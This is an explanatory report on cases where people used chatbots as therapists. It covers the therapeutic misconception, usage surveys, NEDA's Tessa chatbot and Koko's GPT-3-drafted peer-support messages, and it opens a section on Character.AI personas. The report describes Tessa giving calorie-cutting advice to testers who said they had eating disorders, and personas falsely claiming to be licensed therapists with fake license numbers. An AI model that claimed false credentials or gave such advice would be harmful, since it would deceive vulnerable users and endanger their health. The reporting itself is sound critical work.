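# Harm cases in which users treated chatbots as their therapist or counselor

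## What it means to treat a chatbot as a therapist

Many people now talk to chatbots about things they might otherwise take to a therapist or counselor, such as breakups, panic, a bad month at work, and sometimes thoughts of suicide. Since 2023, some of them have come to harm or run serious risks after confiding in a chatbot. Lawsuits and new laws have followed, and much of the argument is about what users thought they were talking to and whether anyone had told them otherwise.

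Rule-based chatbots can send only replies that people wrote in advance, while generative chatbots compose new ones with a language model, a system that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Some generative chatbots are general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others are companion chatbots, such as Character.AI or Replika, designed for continuing social or emotional conversation, often through a persona (a character with a name and description that the model is told to play).

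Different kinds of chatbots can end up in the role of caregiver. An organization may offer a chatbot as help, as the US National Eating Disorders Association did with Tessa. A persona may claim a license, or a companion character may become a confidant. Users may explicitly give a general-purpose assistant the role, or gradually come to treat it as a caregiver. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, saw some of this gradual change in its own data, where long counseling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

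### The therapeutic misconception

This mistake is usually called the therapeutic misconception, a name that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues Loren Roth and Charles Lidz gave it in their research on clinical trials. In 1982 they reported on interviews with psychiatric patients who had enrolled in trials that used placebos and assigned treatments at random. Many of the patients nevertheless believed that someone had picked their medication because it was best for them personally, as Henderson, Churchill and colleagues recount in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (2007).

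People can make this mistake even when they understand how a study is designed. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, an account of a 2021 lecture by Appelbaum, describes one of the interviews, with a 25-year-old college-educated woman who had joined a study comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She explained the design well, including the placebo group and the random assignment. But when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be chosen, she had no idea and hoped it wasn't by chance. She correctly defined "random" as a lottery, then wondered aloud whether this study worked that way and decided that it did not.

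She knew the facts but set them aside in her own case. Ignorance was also common. In a 1987 survey of 88 participants in psychiatric research, 60% did not know about the random assignment and 44% did not recognize that they might get a placebo. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) used hypothetical trials to test whether a better explanation of how research differs from care would help. Among 154 participants, those who watched a video on placebos, randomization and blinding before the standard consent procedure averaged 26.4 on a misconception scale from 10 to 50, compared with 30.9 for the rest, according to Psychiatric News. The video reduced the misconception but did not come close to removing it.

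In *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023) extended the term to users of mental-health chatbots who underestimate the technology's restrictions and overestimate its ability to provide therapeutic support. Their example is an invented patient, Jane, whose therapist recommends a chatbot to monitor her mood between sessions and explains that this is its purpose. Jane finds the chatbot easier to confide in than the therapist. When she later mentions suicidal thoughts, the chatbot offers exercises, reading and helplines, and alerts the therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed because she had expected the chatbot itself to give her the care that the therapist gave.

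They describe four routes to the misconception:

- Companies market their products in the vocabulary of treatment while labelling them as something less. Woebot's website stated that the app should "not replace clinical care", and also advertised it as support for when traditional care is unavailable.
- Users form a "digital therapeutic alliance", a sense of working with the chatbot toward shared goals, which exists only on the user's side.
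- Developers leave some groups out of the design and the training data, so a user from one of those groups expects help and gets poor or harmful advice.
- A chatbot available at all hours gives people the feeling that they are managing their health independently, while their isolation and lack of access to care go unaddressed.

An article in The Conversation groups marketing and the alliance under company practice, and bias and lost autonomy under the design of the technology. These categories overlap, since companies cultivate the alliance through design, by giving a chatbot human qualities and warm phrasing. Bias also seems to fit the concept less well than the others, because bad advice is a product defect that can hurt even a user who fully understands the product.

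The term "therapeutic misconception" is also used more loosely for chatbots than it was for trials. Henderson and colleagues deliberately left overestimated benefit out of their definition, because a person can hope for too much from a trial and still understand what a trial is for. Others call that error "therapeutic misestimation", a term that *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* credits to Horng and Grady. They distinguish misconception, an error about what kind of thing is going on, from misestimation, an error about how much good or harm it will do. As applied to chatbots, therapeutic misconception covers both errors and means a user's mistaken belief that a system is giving them therapeutic care, or more of it than it can give. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is treating their depression makes the first error, and someone who correctly takes a wellness app for self-help but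 expects it to cope with a crisis makes the second.

Chatbot users also have no equivalent of the consent interview, in which someone whose job includes correcting the mistake meets with a trial participant before the trial starts. A ChatGPT user accepts the terms of service, perhaps to get help with homework, and may begin to use the chatbot as a counselor months later.

### Person, qualification, duty of care

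"Treating a chatbot as a therapist" can involve quite different beliefs. A user may believe that the chatbot is a person. A user may believe that it is qualified, meaning that it has the training or license of a professional. Or a user may believe that it has taken on a duty of care: that it keeps confidences, watches over the user, and would act in an emergency. These can come apart, and the notices that companies display do not address them equally well. (Disclosure, in what follows, means any statement by the provider or the chatbot about what the chatbot is and what it cannot do.)

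An identity disclosure is a notice that the user is talking to a machine. It can correct the belief that the chatbot is a person without changing the user's feeling that it is one. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon cite a study in which Woebot's users felt it was "a real person that showed concern", although Woebot reminded them that it was not. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) cites another in which 18 of 24 users of Woebot and a similar app, Wysa, reported bonds with the chatbot. All 18 may still have known that they were talking to a machine. *Chatbots and Us* (Bélisle-Pipon and Khawaja) uses a separate term, "relationship misconception", for the further belief that a companion chatbot returns the user's attachment.

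An identity disclosure doesn't address qualifications, because a user can know that a chatbot is an AI and still believe it has clinical training. That belief calls for a status disclosure, a notice that the chatbot is not a licensed professional and does not provide treatment. Labeling the chatbot a therapist can undo the notice. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* recommends against describing AI characters as therapists, licensed or unlicensed, because assistants give solutions and companions act as friends, and a therapist does neither.

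Notices mostly fail to address users' belief that a chatbot owes them a duty of care. A therapist owes a client confidentiality, but clinicians in the United States and Canada also have a duty to protect others from a dangerous client and may break confidentiality to do so. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon point out that these rules do not bind chatbots that are not classed as medical devices, and that users may assume they do. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned people against treating ChatGPT as a therapist because the conversations have no legal confidentiality. A user can know that ChatGPT is unlicensed software and still suppose that the conversation is as private as a therapy session, or that a sufficiently alarming message would lead someone to intervene.

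Correcting these beliefs would take a plain statement of who can read the conversation, whether anyone is monitoring it, and what happens in an emergency. The statement would vary by product, since Jane's chatbot had a therapist attached and a general-purpose assistant normally has none. The closest thing in common use is the referral message, which directs the user to a helpline, a professional or another person. It doesn't tell the user that nobody is on the way, and a user could plausibly take it as a sign that the system has detected a problem and is monitoring the conversation. Experiments are needed to find out how much notices change these beliefs.

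Some people who confide in a chatbot understand that it is not a therapist. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a forum for ChatGPT users, gives a sample post whose writer calls ChatGPT better than "my real therapist", and another defending its use for therapy because therapy is so expensive. The samples are synthetic or anonymized, so they illustrate a type of post and don't document a particular person, but both writers plainly know the difference between a chatbot and a therapist. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) notes that people with depressive symptoms may turn to ChatGPT when human support is unavailable or confiding in someone feels risky. Some of them know what it is and use it because they have no better option.

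Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, left the first well-known record of people confiding in a chatbot they knew was a computer program. His program ELIZA, which he described in 1966, could imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested storing people's conversations to examine, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts.

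### How many people do this

Estimates for the United States range from a tenth to a third of adults, mostly because researchers asked different people different questions. In early 2026, KFF (2026), a health-policy research organization, and Pew Research Center, in *Americans and AI* (2026), each polled a nationally representative sample of adults. A team from the research institute RAND and several universities surveyed young people twice, for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). The highest figure comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* by Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), who recruited from a commercial online panel and warn against treating their sample as representative.

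| Survey | Sample and date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Seeking mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| McBain and colleagues (2025) | 1,058 people aged 12–21, February–March 2025 | Ever seeking "advice or help" from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
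| McBain and colleagues (2026) | 1,009 people aged 12–21, November 2025 | Ever asking a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49, October 2025 | Using AI at least one day in a typical week "to discuss or deal with" mental health concerns | 35% |

KFF's 16% includes people who looked up a symptom. Only 9% of adults had talked through personal mental health concerns with an AI tool as they might with a companion, which is closer to what happens in therapy. That share is close to Pew's 10%. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports higher use among younger adults. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had sought mental health advice from AI, compared with 14% of insured adults.

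Some of the rise among young people from 13.1% to 19.2% may be an artifact of wording, because the later survey added "stressed" to the list of feelings and Character.AI and Meta AI to the list of examples. The 2026 paper also dates the earlier survey to 2024, but the earlier paper puts the fieldwork in February and March 2025, which would make the gap about nine months. In the later survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for such advice had told nobody about it. This bears more directly on harm than the rise does, because if the chatbot fails them, the people around them may not know to check.

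People who use AI for health do not always trust it to keep their information private. In KFF's poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, with similar majorities among those who use AI for health. The heaviest users may differ from other users. Ueda and colleagues classed 5.5% of their sample as heavy users, and these people rated AI support and human counseling almost equally. Respondents with suicidal thoughts in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjustment for other characteristics. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it is unclear whether the suicidal thoughts or the heavy use came first.

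Company studies yield much smaller numbers because they count messages or conversations instead of people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that self-expression was a small share of use, and ITPro gives the share of messages about relationships or personal reflection as 1.9%. For Claude, Anthropic counted "affective conversations", which included interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship and romantic roleplay. These made up 2.9% of chats in a study of over 4.5 million conversations, according to the summary *Claude for Affective Use*. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports roughly 6%, but it counts any request about what to do in one's personal life, including careers and money. These figures don't contradict the polls, since a person who sends ChatGPT two hundred messages about work and four about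 a divorce can count toward Pew's 10% while adding very little to the share of messages about personal matters.

### What to ask of a case, and what to believe

The cases can be compared on four points: what the user took the chatbot to be, what its messages claimed about it, what notice existed and where, and what followed, including which parts the parties dispute. The location of a notice matters because users may see a sentence in the terms of service, a line under the text box and a reminder during a conversation at very different times, or never. The user's belief is usually the hardest point to establish. In several cases the user has died, and others must infer the belief from what the user typed.

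The strongest evidence is a court's finding of fact after a trial, because each side has had the chance to challenge the other's evidence. When a US judge declines to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true. A settlement normally produces no finding of fact.

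Published chat logs are the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but they are less reliable when incomplete, because a lawyer or journalist who selects twenty messages out of thousands is trying to make a point. Even a complete log gives limited information about why someone sought guidance and how they acted afterwards, as Anthropic acknowledges about the transcripts in its own research.

An investigator's test, in which a reporter or researcher poses as a user, shows how a product behaved on a given day with given prompts, but it can't show what a particular user saw a year earlier on another version. Short tests may also make a product look safer than it is. Chandra and colleagues gave three open-source mental-health chatbots 50 direct crisis prompts, and the chatbots supplied appropriate resources 85% to 92% of the time. In longer conversations with simulated patients who expressed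 distress indirectly, all three missed it in some runs. A language model played the patients, so these results may not show how often real users would meet the same failure.

A company's answer is harder to weigh. The company holds the full logs and knows which notices it displayed and when, so it may be the only good source on those points. But it is also defending itself and chooses what to release. A concession that hurts its position counts for more than a denial. An announcement of a new safeguard is good evidence about the product from that date on, but it does not prove that the lack of the safeguard caused an earlier harm.

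A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, carries the least weight on its own because it contains one side's allegations, written to persuade and not yet tested in court. Its dated quotations from messages deserve more trust, since the other side can check them against its records and inventing one would be a foolish risk. Its claims about what the user believed or what caused a death are inferences from those messages, and they remain allegations however vivid the quotations are.

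## Chatbots supplied by mental-health organizations: Tessa and Koko

In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, put a chatbot named Tessa on its website. NEDA took it down on May 30, 2023, after several people who work with eating disorders reported that Tessa had given them advice on losing weight. Visitors had better reason to rely on Tessa than on most chatbots, because a well-known patient organization offered it and researchers had published two studies of it. But those studies covered an earlier version of the software, and the trial enrolled only women who did not yet have an eating disorder.

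### A scripted course for women at risk

Tessa began as a cheaper substitute for human encouragement in Student Bodies, an online eating-disorder prevention program from researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere. The program worked better when a person guided users through it, but moderators cost too much for a program meant to reach large numbers of women. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team tried to give part of the moderator's job to a chatbot. NEDA funded the work, and X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

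The course, Body Positive, had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, critical comments, exercise and bingeing. It was designed for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. Tessa was a rule-based chatbot that used a script the researchers wrote. It started the conversations in a fixed order, and the team encouraged users to complete two a week.

This version of Tessa used some artificial intelligence to help choose replies, but not to compose them. An X2AI algorithm sorted users' messages into positive, negative and unsure, and a crisis module from the company's wider platform reacted to keywords. Chan and colleagues therefore call Tessa a "hybrid model". Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, go further and argue that its inappropriate replies show it was never truly rule-based. Their example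 doesn't support this very well. When a user wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" This was a stock line that several other unhappy users also received, and the researchers used the sorting algorithm to fix the problem.

Prewritten replies go wrong when users don't answer as the writers expected. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa a total of 52,129 comments. Seven researchers divided up the transcripts each month and looked for bad replies. Some of the worst were misplaced praise. When Tessa asked users to set a small healthy-eating goal, one wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa suggested a pat on the back for "this hard work". The team changed the line to a neutral thank-you, but they acknowledge that this still left the goal unchallenged.

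The crisis module could also trigger by mistake. When one user wrote that negative conversations about their body were only hurting them, Tessa asked about suicidal thoughts and then got stuck in a loop until the user wrote "I broke the bot" and never returned. Another user asked whether Tessa was the only one who would know what they told it, and Tessa directed them back to the course. The research team was reading the transcripts, and although the introduction had covered privacy, this user evidently still wondered about it. After further repairs, the team reviewed 26,305 lines of user comments from March 10, 2020, onward and found only a few minor errors.

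The introduction also explained what to do in a crisis and accurately described Tessa's limits. According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, who built Tessa, users were warned that no person was moderating in real time and that the chatbot "will say things that may seem off".

The researchers also used a screening survey to exclude anyone with signs of a clinical or subclinical eating disorder and refer them to other help, including NEDA's helpline. But only 210 of the 2,409 users completed the survey. The other 2,199 came through social media, some of them anonymously, so the researchers knew little about most of the people whose messages they were reading, some of whom may well have had an eating disorder.

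The randomized trial had a better-defined sample. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Their average age was 21, according to The Hospitalist. Concerns about weight and shape fell more in the chatbot group at both three months (d = 0.20) and six months (d = 0.19). The d value is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Overall symptoms of disordered eating also improved more in the chatbot group at three months (d = 0.29), but the difference was no longer significant at six. The groups did not differ in how much they gave up the thin ideal, or in depression or anxiety.

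In the trial's most encouraging result, the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group at three months (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 4.11) and 2.13 times as high at six months (1.26 to 3.59). Those intervals are wide, and a waiting list is easy to outperform and cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the course material. Still, the trial gave NEDA a reasonable basis for offering the scripted course to women like those in the sample. It did not test Tessa's effect on people who already had an eating disorder.

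### New software and new users

NEDA initially kept close to that purpose. It offered Tessa to visitors at risk but not to people who appeared to have an eating disorder, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). It advertised Tessa on Instagram as "a wellness chatbot" that would introduce coping skills, according to Jordan News' *A wellness chatbot is offline after its ‘harmful’ on weight loss*. Cass ran the software for free.

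Later in 2022 Cass added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR the change was part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature". Tessa could now give answers that nobody had written or checked. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed.

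Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating-disorders association in Massachusetts, gave an early warning that October. Her screenshots showed Tessa urging her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, advice she considered an example of diet culture. NEDA passed the screenshots on, and the language quickly disappeared. Rauws later said the language was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the Washington University psychologist who helped lead the original team, said her team had not written it.

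Both statements could be true. X2AI's general mental-health chatbot, Tess, had a scripted "depression diet" module of eating tips. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression* (Dosovitsky, Pineda and colleagues, 2020) lists it among Tess's 12 modules for depression. Chan and colleagues mention that keywords could trigger some modules from the company's wider platform during Body Positive. A script written for people with depression could have reached Ostroff that way, but this is only a guess. Whatever the script's source, if Rauws is right, scripted text could also give bad advice about food when nobody with the right expertise was checking all of it.

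Then NEDA announced that it would end its helpline. Nearly 70,000 people had used it in the previous year, and WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that some were suicidal or dealing with abuse. Volunteers described conversations with 11-year-olds. A handful of paid staff and a rotating group of volunteers could not keep up, and replies could take 6 to 11 days. On March 31, 2023, four days after the staff notified NEDA that they had unionized, NEDA told them they would lose their jobs. NEDA denies that the union was the reason and cites demand, waiting times and legal liability.

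On a recording of the call that NPR obtained, NEDA's board chair, Geoff Craddock, spoke of "a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1". An email to volunteers the same day announced a move to "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa". The researchers used "moderated" to mean that the chatbot itself guided the course, but a volunteer on a human helpline could easily have taken it to mean that a person would be watching.

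On June 7, after the withdrawal, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that the helpline and Tessa had been "separate decisions" that people may have conflated, and that NEDA had not meant to suggest that Tessa could provide the helpline's human connection. The board may have made the decisions separately; Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that the closure followed a three-year review. But the call and the email both presented Tessa as what would follow the helpline, so reporters had good reason to call it a replacement.

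That description also changed who was likely to use Tessa. The researchers had referred people with signs of an eating disorder to the helpline instead of Tessa, but NEDA was now closing the helpline and directing people to Tessa. Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR that Tessa was not meant to be "a listening ear, maybe like the helpline was". She also said that it could not "go off the rails", apparently unaware that Cass had changed the software the year before.

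### The tests of May 2023

After NPR reported the helpline's closure on May 24, people went to look at Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, an eating-disorder consultant in recovery from long-standing anorexia, asked it how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, Tessa replied that as an "AI-powered chatbot" its role was to "provide support and guidance to individuals who are struggling with eating disorders". The reply identified Tessa accurately, but it also promised help to a group that the trial had excluded.

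Maxwell asked Tessa whether she could lose weight safely without engaging her eating disorder, and Tessa said yes. It recommended a weekly weight-loss target, a calorie deficit, calorie tracking and regular weighing. Maxwell told Yahoo Life (*An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice*, 2023) that when she asked whether the eating tips would help her lose weight, Tessa described the Body Positive program instead. Tessa was probably alternating between scripted and generated replies in the same conversation, and a user would have had trouble telling them apart.

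The psychologist Alexis Conason, who treats eating disorders, then tried a harder case. She wrote that she had gained weight and hated her body, and that her therapist had advised against weight loss because she had an eating disorder. The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023) reports that Tessa nevertheless suggested exercise and a balanced diet and, when she asked about cutting calories, gave her a figure and recommended consulting a dietitian or healthcare provider. Tessa therefore gave the advice her therapist had supposedly warned against, and although it referred her to a professional, it didn't suggest that she wait to hear from one before cutting back.

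Doctors told The Wall Street Journal that such advice could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for health reasons. It is dangerous for someone with anorexia, because restricting food is part of the illness. Maxwell said that if she had talked to Tessa while ill, "I don't believe I would be here today." Her history and work make her a good judge of the danger, but she was describing what might have happened.

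All the publicized conversations came from people testing the chatbot, and nearly all of the testers worked in the field. Besides Maxwell and Conason, they included an employee of an eating-disorder treatment company. Ostroff had reported the earlier problem as the head of an association. Later accounts often don't make clear that the conversations were tests. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* describes harmful advice "to people seeking help", and Psychiatric Times (2025) writes that "users" found the dangerous advice. The testers knew they were talking to a machine and distrusted it from the start, so their conversations are not examples of the therapeutic misconception.

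Ordinary visitors may have received similar advice. The press accounts don't identify any who followed it and were harmed, but a visitor who relapsed in private would have had little reason to call a journalist. Cass, which held the logs, counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that people exchanged with Tessa over the Memorial Day weekend, Thompson said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That rate of one in a thousand offers limited reassurance, because most messages in any conversation are greetings, questions and small talk. A better measure would be how often Tessa gave such advice to people who asked about weight, but Cass's count doesn't provide it. The reports also don't explain how the company decided which messages were unhealthy.

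Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to NEDA. She had told The Daily Dot that the number was more than 2,500. Neither number is strong evidence that Tessa was safe, and the claim that there were no complaints is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's report, which NEDA itself had forwarded seven months earlier.

### Who changed Tessa

NEDA's explanations changed quickly. Sarah Chase, its vice president for communications, had told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script" (*Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*). When Maxwell posted about her test, Chase called it "a flat out lie" in a comment, then deleted her comments after seeing the screenshots. NEDA withdrew Tessa less than 24 hours after Maxwell supplied them. Thompson then spoke of finding a "bug", and NEDA said in a statement, reported in Cheddar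 News' *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, that someone had "hacked" the chatbot over the weekend. Finally, Thompson blamed Cass for adding generative AI without telling NEDA.

Cass was also slow to explain. When The Wall Street Journal first asked whether Tessa had generative features, Rauws said only that some of the company's chatbots did. He later confirmed the 2022 upgrade. His confirmation is the best evidence of what happened, since Cass ran the system and had no obvious reason to invent a change that made the company look careless. It also means that hacking isn't needed to explain what happened.

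Rauws and Thompson still disagree about whether NEDA permitted the upgrade. Rauws says the contract with NEDA covered it. Thompson says that nobody told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused, and NEDA's statement to Cheddar News described an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming". The contract's wording might settle the matter, but none of these accounts quotes it. Rauws also says that earlier in 2023 NEDA notified Cass of an answer from the new feature that fell outside its guidelines. If so, NEDA saw an off-script answer before Maxwell did, though it may not have understood the cause. Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means, and Rauws has declined to give details, citing user privacy.

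Even if NEDA did not know that the chatbot had changed, it was referring patients to it on the basis of a trial and had no working way to learn that it was no longer the version tested. Chan and colleagues had recommended continuing to review transcripts even after the program was "finalized", because changes can introduce new faults. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who knew the scripts best, was no longer involved in development.

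### Why the notice no longer fitted

| | Tessa in the published studies | Tessa online in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | People wrote all of them in advance | Prewritten replies, plus new answers from a generative model |
| Users | Women at risk in the trial; a less certain mix in the design study | Meant for people at risk, but testers who mentioned an eating disorder could use it |
| Questions outside the script | Usually a stock line admitting that Tessa had no answer | Sometimes a new answer, including weight-loss advice |
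| Notice of limits | An introduction: no live moderator, and replies that "may seem off" | Unclear whether users saw the introduction; Cass says generated answers had disclaimers |
| Evidence of benefit | Small improvements in a randomized trial | No trial of this version |

The original warning that replies may seem off prepared users for clumsy mistakes, such as a scripted chatbot congratulating someone for hating themselves. These mistakes are usually obvious, and a user who has read the warning knows to ignore them. Generated diet advice doesn't seem off, because it answers the question fluently and confidently and resembles what many doctors tell patients. Someone with an eating disorder may find it especially convincing, since it agrees with what they already want to do because of their illness.

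The scripted version of Tessa also disclosed its limits whenever a user strayed from the course, by replying that it was still learning and had no good answer yet. This annoyed people, but it was more timely than any disclosure in the introduction. The question-and-answer upgrade removed at least some of these replies, so users were reminded less often that Tessa had not been prepared for their questions.

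When Tessa's audience changed, a different part of the notice became inadequate. A woman at risk mainly needed to know that the course was automated and might misunderstand her, whereas someone with anorexia needed to be told that Tessa was not for her and where to go instead. In the study, the screening survey served that purpose. NEDA did say that Tessa was for people at risk and "not a replacement for treatment", but in a statement to Cheddar News. When Maxwell asked Tessa directly about support for people with eating disorders, it replied that this was its role.

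It is unclear whether visitors in 2023 saw the introduction. NEDA said that the version it withdrew was still running Body Positive, so people who started that course may have seen the introduction. Maxwell typed a question into a text box, and the published accounts of her test and the others mention no introduction. Rauws says that AI-generated answers came with disclaimers, such as a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. Tessa did recommend this in its conversation with Conason. But telling a user to see a professional doesn't reveal that a language model generated the accompanying advice, or that the tested program contained no such advice.

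Sharp, Torous and West argue that results for a rule-based chatbot do not apply to a generative one, or even to the same chatbot after an upgrade. In its statement to Cheddar News, NEDA cited Tessa's "incredibly positive outcomes" in testing before the launch, but that testing was of the scripted version.

NEDA said it would bring Tessa back once it was confident that the chatbot would follow the original scripts. As of May 2025, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues knew of no public setting where that had happened, according to their paper *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (2025). Their own chatbot is rule-based, partly because the clinicians and recovered patients who helped design it thought that was safest. In their trial of 60 people waiting for eating-disorder treatment, the 30 who used the chatbot improved more over three months than the 30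 who received written information on the same topics. The trial was small and excluded people at high medical or psychiatric risk, but its participants already had eating disorders. Fitzsimmons-Craft is now running a similar trial for adults with clinical or subclinical eating disorders, according to Power's *Digital Chatbot for Eating Disorders*.

### Koko: machine-drafted messages from peers

Tessa's users knew they were talking to a chatbot but could not know how it had changed. At Koko, a nonprofit peer-support service, users expected to hear from other people, but a language model had drafted some of the messages they received. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) reports that Koko, on the chat platform Discord, promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you" and said they were not therapists or counselors. The helpers' status was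 therefore clear, but it was unclear whether a person or a language model had written the messages.

Koko users describe problems, and other users write back. In October 2022, Koko let helpers request a draft from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which they could edit, send or reject. Its co-founder Rob Morris announced the test on Twitter on January 6, 2023. About 4,000 people had received some 30,000 messages through it. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Morris drew criticism for also writing that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

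Most readers took this to mean that Koko had fooled people in distress and told them afterwards. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said they had misread it. He said the "people" were himself and his team, and that users had known all along. By his account, Koko had introduced the idea when users joined, and each such message was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*, citing New Scientist, reports that recipients did not appear to have been alerted up front. It also quotes Morris calling the feature "opt-in". That clearly describes the helpers, who decided whether to use a draft. Recipients, by Morris's account, could decide whether to read a message after seeing the label.

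Morris was in a position to know what the label said, and thousands of users could easily have contradicted a false claim about it. But even if every message had the label, recipients may not have understood from it that an AI had drafted the message. Koko Bot was already the name of the program that ran the service. When a Vice reporter tried Koko, a chatbot asked for the topic, collected the problem and offered helpers a few stock openings. A regular user could have read "in collaboration with Koko Bot" as a reference to this familiar routine and still assumed that a person had written the message. "An AI program drafted this message, and a person reviewed it" would have been clearer.

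The clarification also changes what can be concluded from the experiment. If "people" meant the team, Koko had no evidence that its users lost interest on learning about the AI. It had only Morris's impression that the messages felt "sterile" and that he could recognize the ones helpers had barely edited. If recipients saw the label, they gave the higher ratings despite it. But the ratings don't show that GPT-3 wrote better support than people, because helpers chose which drafts to send and recipients may have liked the faster replies regardless of the wording.

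There was also a dispute over consent, and no ethics board had reviewed the test. Morris argued that it would count as exempt research at a university because everyone agreed to terms when joining, Koko collected no identifying information and the test added no risk. Gizmodo held that a private service outside formal medicine did not need ethics-board approval. At a university, however, an ethics board or its staff would usually confirm an exemption, while here Morris, who wanted to run the test, made that judgment himself. Agreeing to use a peer-support service is also a weak form of consent to an experiment on how the support is written.

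Critics objected mainly to the mental-health setting. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* quotes the bioethicist Art Caplan as saying that anyone wanting to set back AI in mental health should "start exactly this way". John Torous, a psychiatrist who later co-wrote the commentary on Tessa with Sharp and West, told Gizmodo that people seeking such help are vulnerable and that companies departing from standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable if the AI made a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the volunteers who pressed send. These volunteers were also users of the service, some of them seeking support themselves, and had no training in judging whether a well-written reply was safe.

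None of these reports describes anyone harmed by an AI-assisted message. Koko had ended the test after a few days, before it became public. After the criticism, Morris wrote that Koko's clinical advisory board was meeting to discuss guidelines for future experiments, including when to seek ethics approval.

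## Chatbot characters that claim to be licensed therapists

Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others, and Meta's AI Studio does much the same inside Instagram. A search for "licensed therapist" on Character.AI returns characters whose descriptions claim they are licensed. Since 2025, reporters, consumer advocates and a state investigator have asked such characters about their qualifications. The characters claimed degrees and years of experience and gave false license numbers. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, responds that its characters are fiction and that every chat carries a disclaimer. Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026 over Emilie, a character that said it was a psychiatrist.

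### How a character gets a license number

Creating a character takes little work. Character.AI has a single screen with boxes for a name, tagline, description, greeting, voice and search tags, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025). The federation, an association of consumer groups, sent this request for an investigation to state attorneys general, licensing boards and the Federal Trade Commission, and 21 other organizations signed it. With Meta's tool, the creator enters a description of up to 1,000 characters, and the tool suggests a name and tagline. The creator doesn't have to be a therapist and writes almost none of the character's messages apart from the greeting.

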